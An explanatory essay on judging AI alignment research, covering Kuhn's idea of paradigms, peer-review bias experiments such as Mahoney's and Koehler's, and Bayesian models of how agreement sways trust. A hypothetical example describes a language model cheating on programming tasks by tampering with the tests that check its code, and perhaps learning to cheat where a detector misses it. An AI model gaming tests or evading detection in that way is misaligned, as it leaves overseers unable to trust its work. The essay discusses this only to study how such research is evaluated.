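# Judging the quality of AI alignment research when reviewers favour conclusions they share

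## What evaluators of alignment research have to judge, and why it is hard

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, while ensuring that people can still oversee and correct them. It includes theorems about idealised agents, experiments on language models and essays about what could go wrong. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, because methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in its announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Researchers in the field disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them. Evaluators therefore have few shared standards for judging the work, and may end up trusting the people who already agree with them.

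Several kinds of evaluator face this problem, and they decide different things. Funders choose among proposed projects. AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants at most 500 words at the first stage to explain the problem and their approach. Journals and conferences judge whether finished work is worth publishing and reading. Hiring panels look at past work and guess what a candidate will do over the next several years.

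Individual researchers also evaluate research whenever they choose whose results to build on. They often do this without formal review, because much alignment work appears as preprints and forum posts. The founders of a new journal for the field complain in *An alignment journal features and policies* that feedback on such work is very uneven, and that most of the work gets deep expert review only if it becomes very popular.

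### Paradigms, and fields without one

Alignment researchers often call their field "preparadigmatic", a term that goes back to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The sense of Kuhn's "paradigm" that matters for evaluation is a concrete piece of exemplary work that a whole scientific community recognises and that supplies it, for a time, with model problems and solutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and serves as the standard against which scientists measure a proposed solution. People in a preparadigmatic field do not yet share problems, methods or standards, so a reviewer has no agreed exemplar to compare new work with.

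Kuhn's main example is the study of light before Newton. One school thought light was particles coming off bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it by something the eye emits. Each school treated as central the observations that its own theory explained best. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn argues that nobody can select, evaluate or criticise findings without some background of theory and method. Where the field does not provide that background, people bring it from a metaphysical outlook, another science, or personal and historical accident. Kuhn warned that his division into periods before and after a paradigm was "much too schematic", since each early school had something much like a paradigm of its own. That qualification fits alignment fairly well, because a research agenda, meaning a programme of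 connected work based on a particular view of the problem, usually comes with its own idea of what good work looks like.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth (2021) advised newcomers to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, tools, agenda and strategy. He thought this would help them get paid and get useful replies, and would also help the field move towards a paradigm, since ideas have to spread before people can share them. He recommended doing this on the online forum LessWrong. One reader warned in reply that one could also see the forum as a meeting place for people who engage only with certain sub-problems and certain styles of work.

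Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks the advice gets Kuhn backwards. On his reading, paradigms arise when someone solves a problem that people in rival camps already regarded as important, not when researchers explain themselves to one another until they settle on an average of their views. On this view, a researcher should find out which problems the other camps care about and work on them with her own methods.

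The history of electricity in Kuhn's chapter mostly supports Kwa. Benjamin Franklin's theory won because it explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge that had puzzled everyone. But the jar came from people who thought electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it. At the time, that belief could hardly explain the known facts of attraction and repulsion, so a reviewer from a rival school would have had respectable reasons for rejecting the work that led to the jar.

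Other researchers object to applying Kuhn's vocabulary to alignment at all. Kuhn wrote about fields that aim at discovery, where people can disagree about what counts as progress. Alignment aims to produce a powerful AI system that is safe, and its researchers agree far more about that goal than about how to reach it. On this view, alignment is more like a large engineering project such as the Apollo programme. Kuhn's text gives the objection some support. When he linked the founding of specialist journals to a science's first paradigm, he made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet an outside need.

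Disagreement about theory is a bigger problem for evaluators of alignment research than for engineers, who can build the thing and see whether it works. The essay *Disagreements about Alignment* points out that nobody can yet run that test on the systems alignment researchers worry about most, and that the first real trial might also be the only one.

### Four questions that hide inside "is it good?"

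An evaluator can ask whether a piece of work is correct, whether it is new, whether it would help if it were right, and whether its method is sound. A method is sound if it would probably have exposed the error had the claim been false. Correctness and soundness are separate questions, because a sloppy study can reach a true conclusion.

Institutions weigh these questions differently. The Alignment Journal, which named its first editorial board in 2026, accepts papers mainly on correctness, insight and value. It does not require strict novelty, so a good synthesis can qualify. AISI's fund looks for originality beyond incremental improvement. For usefulness, the journal asks that a paper be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, while AISI asks for relevance to its research priorities and a path to practical impact. These criteria are reasonable, but they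 don't include a way for reviewers to tell whether a paper meets them, which is a problem in every kind of alignment work.

Alex Turner and colleagues proved theorems about a simple mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They showed that if the environment has certain symmetries, and the rewards in any assignment are shuffled among the states, the best strategy for most of the shuffled versions involves gaining power or keeping options open. A competent mathematician can check the argument line by line, and a literature search will show whether anyone had proved it before. But checking the proof can't settle whether the theorems help with real AI systems, because they count goals in a particular way, and training may not pick goals in anything like that way. *Disagreements about Alignment* raises the same kind of doubt about results proved in idealised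 settings, including that "most of the time" in a theorem may not match "most of the time" in the world.

In a hypothetical experiment of a common type, a team trains a language model not to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. The rate of cheating over 1,000 tasks falls from 20% to 5%. Reviewers know how to check this result. They can ask for a rerun on fresh tasks, a comparison model that had the same amount of training without the new technique, and evidence that the model hasn't just learned to cheat where the detector misses it. They will argue much longer about whether the result matters. The Alignment Journal would probably decline the paper without review, since its list of common rejections includes unprincipled training techniques evaluated mainly by performance. A reviewer who expects safety to come from steady, measured improvements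 to current models would consider the same paper central to the field.

The last case is a conceptual proposal from 2018, in which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested that people could supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them debate a question in front of a human judge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists this among his examples of conceptual work in a 2025 essay on whether AI could take over alignment research. He also describes the worry that human experts might one day be unable to judge superhuman research this way, just as a large team of crowd workers seems badly placed to judge new research in string theory, even with AIs debating the relevant points for them. In 2018 a reviewer could check whether the idea was new and whether the argument was coherent. To judge whether debate would help, she had to imagine how future systems would argue and how people would judge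 them, and a colleague who imagined this differently had no experiment to show her.

### Why conceptual work is hardest

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work improves a number, such as a model's error in predicting text or its rate of cheating. Other work is more like ordinary science. Whether an experiment was well run and what it means are fuzzier questions, but experts have a good record of reaching consensus on them. He attributes this to feedback from experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof, and notes that fields seem harder to evaluate where these are scarce. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, for example, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Conceptual research has neither when someone needs to judge it. People think and argue about the work, and nothing afterwards reveals the answer. He considers the human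 record here "pretty weak", though better than nothing, and cites lasting disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics.

The work that evaluators have to judge changes as models improve. Researchers can now run experiments on ideas that were once purely theoretical, including supervision methods.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research, which seems right for correctness and method but less secure for usefulness. The cheating experiment is entirely empirical, but the step from "this worked on our model" to "this brings us closer to a safe, much more capable system" is conceptual reasoning. Carlsmith accepts something close to this when he says that an argument for a system's safety is partly a conceptual project, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. He also reports that some people think conceptual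 alignment research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant, so two reviewers who disagree in this way could accept every fact in a paper and still give it opposite scores.

### Credence, bias and noise

A little probability makes these disagreements easier to describe. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number between 0 and 1. Odds express the same belief as a ratio of the credence for a claim to the credence against it, so a credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a piece of evidence:

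new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the claim is that the anti-cheating method would also work on a much more capable model. Reviewer A starts with a probability of 0.2 that the claim is true, and thinks the published result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 0.43. Reviewer B starts at 0.8 and uses the same likelihood ratio, so his odds go from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 0.92. Both have reasoned correctly and still disagree widely, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either is being unfair.

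Reviewer C thinks that tests on today's models provide no evidence about much stronger ones. She assigns their results a likelihood ratio of 1, so none of them will change her view. *Disagreements about Alignment* describes a spectrum from researchers who think that success on weaker systems would carry over to human-level ones to researchers who, like Reviewer C, think it would be no evidence. It suggests that this disagreement may be the biggest barrier to agreeing on the foundations of different agendas. More experiments on current models won't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides differ on how much such experiments prove.

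Reviewers' scores can be wrong because of bias, which is error that reviewers share in one direction, or noise, which is scatter between them. Suppose a paper has a true value on a ten-point scale, and each reviewer's score is off by the same bias b plus a random error with standard deviation s. If the random errors are independent, the average score of n reviewers has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. With a bias of 1 point and noise of 2 points, the expected squared error is 5 for one reviewer, 2 for four and 1.25 for sixteen. Adding reviewers can never bring it below 1, and the scores won't reveal the bias, because reviewers who share an error agree with one another.

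In most sciences, events eventually expose an error that researchers share, as when a bridge falls or a drug fails its trial. Shared errors about the usefulness of alignment research may come to light too late, or not at all, so in the meantime evaluators have to rely on their own view of the problem. Wentworth passes on one fund manager's rough account of how people got grants for alignment research from the Long-Term Future Fund. They showed in the application or in their public writing that they understood the alignment problem and had a serious strategy, or someone the managers already trusted vouched for them. Wentworth also told applicants that the people awarding the money cared more about a plausible path to usefulness than about agreement with any position in the field's disputes.

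A fund manager can judge whether an applicant understands the problem only by comparing the applicant's account with her own. This leaves plenty of room for an agreement effect, the tendency to rate the same work higher when its conclusion matches one's own beliefs. She can't easily hand the decision to an expert either, because alignment is what philosophers call a cognitive island, a field where it takes expertise to tell who the experts are. When she gives a proposal a low score, she can't tell from the score whether the proposal is weak or only starts from a different view of the problem.

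## Do reviewers favour conclusions they already hold?

When a reviewer gives a low score to a paper she disagrees with, the paper may be weak, or she may have marked it down for its conclusion. Psychologists have tried to separate these explanations by sending different reviewers the same study with different results. If reviewers rate identical method sections differently, the results are probably influencing them. Most of these experiments find that reviewers favour studies whose results they agree with. But the most famous experiments are small, and people often cite them alongside studies of other biases, which call for different remedies.

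### Mahoney's five manuscripts

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to 75 psychologists who had been guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. The journal promoted behaviourism, an approach that relies heavily on rewards to change what people do, so he assumed its reviewers shared that outlook. The manuscript addressed an ongoing dispute over whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists almost uniformly denied that it does.

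Mahoney had invented the experiment that the manuscript described. One group of preschool children won toy prizes for solving more puzzles, a second group could play with the puzzles but won nothing, and a third had no access to them. After a six-week break, the researchers measured how the children did without rewards. Mahoney wrote five versions of the manuscript with the same introduction, method and bibliography, and assigned 15 reviewers to each at random. In the congenial version, the results supported the use of rewards. For the uncongenial version, he swapped the rewarded group's data with the second group's. Another version left out the results. The last two gave ambiguous results, which he interpreted in the discussion section in favour of rewards in one version and against them in the other.

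Reviewers returned 67 reports, and Mahoney scored the ratings in them from 0 to 6. For the overall recommendation, 0 meant reject, 2 accept with major revisions, 4 accept with minor revisions and 6 accept.

| Average rating | Congenial results | Uncongenial results | No results | Mixed results, congenial discussion | Mixed results, uncongenial discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
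| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Reviewers who noticed an error | 25% | 71% | 36% | 54% | 29% |

Reviewers rated the same method 1.8 points lower when it produced results they presumably disliked. One reviewer of the version with welcome results wrote "I find little to criticize", while a reviewer of the version with unwelcome results found "so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to begin. Reviewers who saw no results recommended the paper about as strongly as those who saw welcome ones, so in the recommendations the bias mainly penalised unwelcome results. The ambiguous versions did worst, whichever side the discussion section supported.

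The last row of the table comes from a mistake Mahoney hadn't noticed before sending the manuscript out. The method section described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results showed data for twelve. Only a quarter of the reviewers who liked the results pointed out the mistake, compared with 71% of those who didn't like them.

However, the experiment is weaker than its reputation suggests. The figures for the error correspond to 3 reviewers out of 12 and 10 out of 14, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more of the twelve had spotted it. The pattern reversed in the two ambiguous versions, where more reviewers noticed the error when the discussion supported their side. Mahoney's confidence intervals don't help readers judge the size of the effects, because he mistakenly centred each one on the t statistic, which measures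 a difference relative to its noise, instead of on the difference itself.

Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they had reviewed for instead of asking them, and some may have had doubts about rewards. On the other hand, they behaved much as they would have in ordinary reviewing. Of the 57 who answered a questionnaire afterwards, only 4 had been somewhat suspicious. This is an advantage because *The present and future of peer review* notes that trials of peer review can depart from normal conditions when participants know they are in an experiment.

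### Experiments with both camps

Mahoney recruited from one camp, so people of any belief might have found the reversed data less believable. To rule this out, people with opposite beliefs must judge the same work. J. J. Koehler tested this in a 1993 paper on how prior beliefs influence scientists' judgements of evidence.

*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes Koehler's first experiment, in which he gave advanced science students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then had them rate studies of low or high quality. They preferred studies that agreed with their new beliefs, and the effect was larger among those with strong beliefs. Because the issues were fictitious, the students had no careers or friendships at stake, but a newly acquired belief was still enough to change how good a study looked to them.

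The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes how Koehler then surveyed working scientists who disagreed about extrasensory perception. He wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom about 74 (38%) replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom about 39 (30%) replied. Each scientist read about a hypothetical "ganzfeld" experiment, in which one person tries to send an image by telepathy to another who is in mild sensory isolation. Koehler varied the study's result and its quality, for instance how the experimenters randomised and how they kept the sender and receiver apart.

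Both the sceptical scientists and the parapsychologists gave higher ratings to studies whose results fitted their beliefs. The effect looked larger among the sceptics, but the difference was significant only at p < 0.10, which is weak evidence from so few people. In their written comments, the sceptics criticised the well-designed study less than the badly designed one, whereas the parapsychologists criticised both equally. This makes it harder to conclude that the sceptics were more closed-minded.

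In both experiments, Koehler found a larger agreement effect on general judgements, such as how good the method was overall, than on specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This is probably because a specific question can be answered from the text, so a reviewer who gets it wrong can be corrected. When she rates a study as a whole, she has to decide which features matter and how much, and her beliefs can affect those decisions without her making an identifiable mistake. Koehler also argued that some of the effect might be defensible on Bayesian grounds, since a surprising result can be a reason to suspect the method.

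Other experiments have found similar effects on political subjects. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes a study by Abramowitz and colleagues, who asked psychologists to review a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. In one version the activists had higher well-being than other students, and in the other they had lower well-being. Left-leaning psychologists preferred the first version. More recently, Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate a fictitious study of relations between majorities and minorities. Those who saw a left-liberal conclusion rated the research design more highly. This average difference suggests that reviewers favour conclusions they share only if most of the researchers leaned left, so it helps to measure reviewers' views directly.

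In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman (2009) asked 94 people to predict a study's findings before reading the report. People whose predictions were confirmed rated the method more highly and found the results more important and more interesting. In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) also reported evidence of confirmation bias within psychology.

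The four studies in *Of preferences and priors*, with 4,010 participants in total, had a better benchmark. Some participants rated the quality of politically relevant research before they knew whether its results suited their side. Others rated it after learning the results, and their preferences and prior beliefs each had a separate effect on their ratings. The distinction matters because a prior belief may rest on evidence, whereas wanting a result to be true is no reason to think the study was well done. The participants were political partisans, though, and expert reviewers might be better or worse at separating their preferences from their beliefs.

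Reasonable use of background knowledge can easily be mistaken for prejudice. Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) sent reviewers a report about treating obesity, with a conventional treatment in one version and an unconventional one in the other, and reviewers favoured the conventional version. In his letter *Biased Reviewers?*, Saul Green responded to Ernst's commentary on the subject by complaining that Ernst had not considered whether the unconventional treatment was scientifically valid or whether there was any rational reason to use it. Green has a point, because a reviewer should be more suspicious of a report that a treatment worked if the treatment has no plausible way of working, even when the methods look the same on paper. Swapping the treatment changes what the reviewer has reason to believe, so the experiment can't by itself show how much of the preference is unfair.

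A reviewer can also know a subject well without agreeing with a paper's conclusions. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators gave lower scores to research proposals close to their own expertise. Experts may see more flaws in work they know well. Anyone who assumes that specialists always favour their own area could therefore correct for bias in the wrong direction.

### Why people find more wrong with unwelcome work

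The usual explanation for the agreement effect goes back to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, which MacCoun describes. They recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it, and gave them two fictitious studies of whether it deters murder. One study compared different states, and the other compared murder rates within states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The experimenters varied which study found that the death penalty deterred murder. Students preferred whichever study supported their view. When the comparison between states favoured the death penalty, one supporter praised how carefully the researchers had selected the states, but when the result was reversed, another complained about flaws in the selection.

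Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, propose that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. The reader judges the argument without further search if it fits those beliefs, but if it conflicts with them, she deliberately searches her memory for material to use against it, and whatever she finds lowers her opinion of it. A rival explanation is that people on each side simply remember more material that favours their side. That would also bias their ratings, but it gives no reason to expect people to come up with more material when an argument is unwelcome.

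To test the model, Edwards and Smith surveyed students' opinions and then, four to six weeks later, had 54 of them rate 14 short arguments on seven issues. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. For example, one argued that the death penalty should be abolished because it could kill innocent people. The instructions told students to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it. On five of the seven issues, students with fairly strong beliefs still rated arguments against their view about half as high as arguments for it.

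On the same five issues, the students spent longer reading the arguments they disagreed with. The experimenters also gave them three minutes per issue to write down their thoughts on one of the conclusions. On those five issues, students who disagreed with the conclusion wrote significantly more points against it than students who agreed, and on three of them they also wrote significantly more thoughts overall. The other two issues, executing minors and checking drivers' blood alcohol, showed no clear effect on ratings or reading time. So the mechanism has decent support, although it doesn't operate on every subject.

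Reviewers who scrutinise a paper harder because they dislike its results find real faults as well as imaginary ones. The inconsistency in Mahoney's manuscript was in every version, and the reviewers who disliked the results were right to point it out. Most of the reviewers who liked the results did not mention it, which was the more damaging failure. An evaluator should therefore check whether an opponent's detailed objection is correct. An ally's report of no problems is weaker evidence than it appears, because the ally may not have looked very hard.

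There is some evidence that reviewers can correct for this bias. Lord and colleagues removed the effect in a 1985 experiment by asking people how they would have judged a study if it had produced the opposite result. Telling people to be unbiased did not remove it. MacCoun also notes that the effect is robust among people with extreme views but hard to reproduce among moderates. Edwards and Smith found a weaker pattern of the same kind in their moderate participants. The correlations between these participants' beliefs and ratings all ran in the expected direction, but few were statistically significant.

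### Two biases that look similar

Some reviewers prefer papers that report an effect to papers that report none, whatever they believed beforehand. Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested this with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, in a study that EASE, an association of science editors, summarises in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*. Each reviewer got one of two versions of a report on a randomised trial, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Those who got the positive version were more likely to recommend it, found fewer errors in it and gave its methods higher scores, although the methods sections were identical.

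These results resemble Mahoney's, but the cause may be different. Both of Mahoney's clear-cut versions reported a difference between the groups of children, so a general preference for positive findings can't easily explain why reviewers preferred one of them. The cause also matters when choosing reviewers. If reviewers favour their own side, those from opposing camps will at least err in different directions, but adding reviewers won't reduce the error from a preference for positive results that they all share.

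The evidence that reviewers prefer positive results is also mixed. Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, showed 800 psychology academics and students an abstract with either statistically significant or non-significant results. They had predicted that significant results would get higher quality ratings, but found no such effect. Sample size did affect the ratings. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small effect. However, only about 6% of the academics they contacted were in the analysis, and rating an abstract is much easier than reviewing a paper.

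Augusteijn and colleagues also suggest that their finding might differ from earlier ones because reviewers may care more about significance when they decide what is publishable than when they judge quality. They cite an experiment by Atkinson and colleagues in which reviewers were a third as likely to reject a manuscript with clearly significant results. Those reviewers often believed they had rejected the paper because of its design. If so, asking reviewers to explain their scores won't reliably reveal what influenced them.

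Researchers' beliefs could also affect the results they produce. Borjas and Breznau looked for this effect in data from an earlier experiment by Breznau and other colleagues. In that experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

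Borjas and Breznau reported that teams who favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes than teams who opposed it. The raw averages were close, but the gap became large and statistically significant after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines and some other characteristics. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap to combinations of five choices the teams made, such as whether to measure immigration as the share of people born abroad or as the yearly flow of migrants. They acknowledged that only 9 of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration, and that the original experiment had not been designed to test whether researchers' views affect their findings.

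Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) then reanalysed the data in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They reproduced the published numbers but found a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also became indistinguishable from zero when they used the outcome measure and model weighting from Breznau and colleagues' earlier paper.

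Borjas and Breznau had tried 883 combinations of specifications and found an effect at the 10% significance level in 88% of them, but running many versions of an analysis doesn't protect against an error they all share. After the reanalysis, it would be unwise to cite the study as evidence that ideology changes findings. Researchers may still have such a bias, but these data don't establish it. The reanalysis also doesn't count against the experiments on reviewers, which randomly assigned different versions of the same work and so didn't depend on choosing the right statistical controls.

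### What carries over to alignment

There is little direct evidence about how alignment researchers review work they disagree with, so the case for expecting an agreement effect among them rests on experiments in other fields. Some features of alignment make the effect more likely. Many people in the field have strong views, and the effect seems to grow with the strength of a belief. Edwards and Smith also found that emotional conviction affected the size and form of the bias, and people who think a mistaken research strategy could lead to catastrophe may well feel strongly about which strategy is right. Alignment reviewers also have to make general judgements, such as whether an agenda is promising, which are much looser than judging whether someone randomised properly. Koehler found the largest effects on general judgements of this sort.

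The experiments may miss the effect where it would do most damage, in judgments of relevance. In Mahoney's study, every reviewer read about the same dispute, and the average rating of its relevance was similarly high in all five groups. Alignment researchers, however, disagree about which work is relevant. Someone who thinks we can learn nothing about much more capable models from tests on current ones may give a paper a low relevance score before reading its results. An experiment that only reverses the results would not detect this.

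An experimenter could fairly easily run Mahoney's experiment on some empirical alignment papers. For the hypothetical study of training a model not to cheat on programming tasks, they could write one version in which the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks and another in which it doesn't, keep the method the same, and send them to reviewers who disagree about whether such training is likely to work. If the optimists rated the method more highly in the first version and the pessimists in the second, that would be direct evidence of an agreement effect in alignment.

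The same method doesn't work for a theorem, because reversing the conclusion would invalidate the proof. It is also difficult to use on conceptual essays, where the argument and the conclusion are hard to separate. For these essays, the short arguments that Edwards and Smith used may be a better guide than the research reports in the other experiments. Their participants judged only whether a reason supported a conclusion, which is much of what a reviewer of conceptual alignment work does. However, they were undergraduates judging very short arguments about social and political issues. Alignment researchers probably have more practice at separating a good argument from a conclusion they like, though nobody knows how much that practice helps.

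It would therefore be a mistake to subtract a published figure, such as Mahoney's 1.8 points, from the scores of reviewers who already share a paper's conclusion. The experiments justify checking for the effect, and an organisation that collects enough reviews can measure it among its own reviewers.

### A test an evaluator can run

The evaluator records what the reviewers believe before they know which papers they will get. The questions should be about specific claims. Asking reviewers how likely they think it is that "training against cheating on today's models will reduce cheating by much more capable ones" is more useful than asking which camp they belong to, because people in the same camp often disagree. It is also better to ask some weeks in advance, as Edwards and Smith did, and to include questions on other subjects. Masnick and Zimmerman asked for people's expectations just before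 showing them the report, and stating a view may make a person more inclined to defend it.

Someone who won't be reviewing then marks each paper as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. Reviewers on both sides score the same papers, preferably with separate scores for correctness, method and usefulness. Suppose paper P supports the claim, paper Q opposes it, and their average method scores on a ten-point scale are as follows.

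| | Paper P (supports the claim) | Paper Q (opposes the claim) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who believe the claim | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Reviewers who doubt the claim | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Believers rate P 1.5 points higher than doubters do, and doubters rate Q 1.0 point higher than believers do. The estimated agreement effect is the average of these two gaps:

agreement effect = ½ × [(7.0 − 5.5) + (6.0 − 5.0)] = 1.25 points

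Comparing the two groups' scores for the same paper removes differences in quality between P and Q. Using a paper from each side also cancels any difference in how generously the groups score overall. If believers gave every paper an extra half point, the first gap would grow by 0.5 and the second would shrink by 0.5, leaving the average unchanged.

A small test will mostly pick up noise. If the random error in individual scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, and n reviewers on each side each score m pairs of papers, the standard error of the estimate is about 2/√(nm), provided the errors are independent. With four reviewers on each side and one pair of papers, the standard error is 1 point, so an effect of 1.25 points could easily be due to chance. With five reviewers on each side and ten pairs, it is about 0.3. A fund that reviews a hundred proposals in a round could collect enough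 scores if it sends some of the same proposals to reviewers who disagree with each other.

Even a clear effect doesn't show which side is wrong. MacCoun points out that whenever we try to detect bias by comparing judges, both could be mistaken. The doubters may have marked P down unfairly, or the believers may have overlooked its flaws. The separate scores can help. If the two sides differ on usefulness but agree on method, they probably view the problem differently but read the work in much the same way. A large gap on a specific question, such as whether the comparison model got the same amount of training, is more worrying, because the answer should be in the paper.

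Errors found later are even more informative. When someone finds a definite mistake in a paper, the evaluator can check which of the original reviewers caught it. If reviewers who disagreed with the conclusion keep catching mistakes that sympathetic reviewers miss, the evaluator should ask the sympathetic reviewers to reread the paper as if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

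## When agreement is evidence of quality, and how much

A reviewer can fairly trust a study less because of its result. If a student reports that water boils at 130°C at sea level, her teacher will suspect the thermometer before he doubts the textbook. Koehler made this argument more generally in the 1993 paper that reported his experiments. A reader with a well-founded belief should expect most sound studies to agree with it. By Bayes' rule, a study that contradicts the belief is more likely than others to have a fault, possibly one that the researchers didn't notice, so the reader should lower her estimate of its quality.

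Koehler also gave arguments against putting a Bayesian approach to scientific judgement into practice. One reason to hesitate is that a reviewer with a badly founded belief will find the argument for this approach just as convincing as a reviewer with a well-founded one will. Another is that if every reviewer marks down surprising studies, a field will take longer to discover its mistakes.

### What one opinion should change

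Suppose an evaluator has a credence of 0.8 in a claim H, for instance that training today's models not to cheat will also reduce cheating by much more capable ones. She asks an unfamiliar thinker whether H is true. She assumes that half the thinkers in the field are reliable on such questions and answer correctly 90% of the time, while the other half answer correctly 50% of the time. Her credence that this thinker is reliable is therefore 0.5, and she expects a correct answer with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

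The thinker says that H is false. Given what the evaluator believes, a reliable thinker would say so with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. Her credence that the thinker is reliable falls to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or about 0.34. Her credence in H should fall too, from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 12 to 7, because the likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.7. The same steps give the figures for a thinker who agrees with her.

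| The thinker says | Credence that the thinker is reliable (was 0.50) | Credence in H (was 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| H is false | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Agreement is some evidence of quality here, though not much. If the evaluator had no view of her own, with a credence of 0.5 in H, neither answer would change her trust in the thinker. If her credence were 0.99, a single disagreement would cut her trust in the thinker to 0.18.

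The effect also shrinks when she knows more about the thinker. If she had already checked his work closely and put his reliability at 0.95, the disagreement would lower it only to 0.91. Koehler's argument can therefore justify only part of the agreement effect. A surprising result gives the reader reason to suspect faults she can't see, but no reason to change her answer to a question she can answer from the paper.

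People do judge sources by whether they agree with them. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, the clearest experimental effect on trust was that people rated a source as more reliable when it made a claim they expected. The direction of this effect fits the model, but the size of such effects can be hard to justify. The UCI School of Social Ecology describes an experiment in which agreeing with an expert about abortion affected people's trust more than twice as much as the expert's credentials did.

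The evaluator in the example trusts the thinker less but still moves towards him, from 0.8 to 0.63. *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2017) explains that Bayesian accounts allow people to give unwelcome evidence less weight, but not to move in the opposite direction unless they have reason to suspect the source or the evidence. In the paper's experiment, 124 students read arguments about issues such as animal testing and school uniforms. On one issue all six arguments were in favour, on another all six were against, and on a third they were evenly mixed. The students rated arguments for their own side more highly, as in most such experiments, but their opinions still moved on average in the direction of the one-sided arguments. The mixed arguments caused no average change. Biased ratings and honest updating can occur in the same person, at least among students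 reading about 120 words at a time.

### Counting the same disagreement twice

It is easy to do this calculation in the wrong order. The evaluator hears the thinker deny H, lowers his reliability to 0.34, and then uses that lower figure to weigh his denial. With a reliability of 0.34 he would be right about 64% of the time, so she multiplies her odds by 0.36 ÷ 0.64 and ends with a probability of 0.70 for H instead of 0.63. She has used his statement twice, first to lower his reliability and then, with less weight as a result, as evidence about H. When a thinker agrees with her, the same mistake takes her to 0.92 instead of 0.90, so both errors favour the view she started with.

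Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake "pre-screening". They argue that it explains why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine so often also disagree about which experts are credible. The mistake is tempting because its first step is correct. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) notes that the agents in its model use Bayes' rule to assess the expert and depart from it only afterwards, when they revise their beliefs about the question itself.

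An error of 0.07 compounds if the evaluator repeats it. Suppose she consults ten thinkers she doesn't know, who reach their views independently and alternately affirm and deny H. Five opinions on each side cancel out, so she should finish where she began, at 0.8. If she double-counts each time, she finishes above 0.99. A colleague who starts at 0.2, hears the same ten people in the same order and makes the same mistake finishes at about 0.01, so evenly split opinions have made them both almost certain, in opposite directions.

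The mistake does most harm when the starting belief is wrong. If H is false, about seven of the ten thinkers will say so, and a correct calculation lowers the evaluator's confidence from 0.8 to 0.12, whatever order she hears them in. If she double-counts, she ends at about 0.02 when she hears the seven critics first, but at 0.92 when she hears the three supporters first, because they raise her confidence so much that she then discounts all seven critics. Someone who enters a field through one research group will probably meet supporters of its views first.

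If H were true, the same habit would usually have led her to the right answer, but with more confidence than her evidence justified. She can't tell which case she is in, since in both she has a growing list of people she considers unreliable because they disagreed with her.

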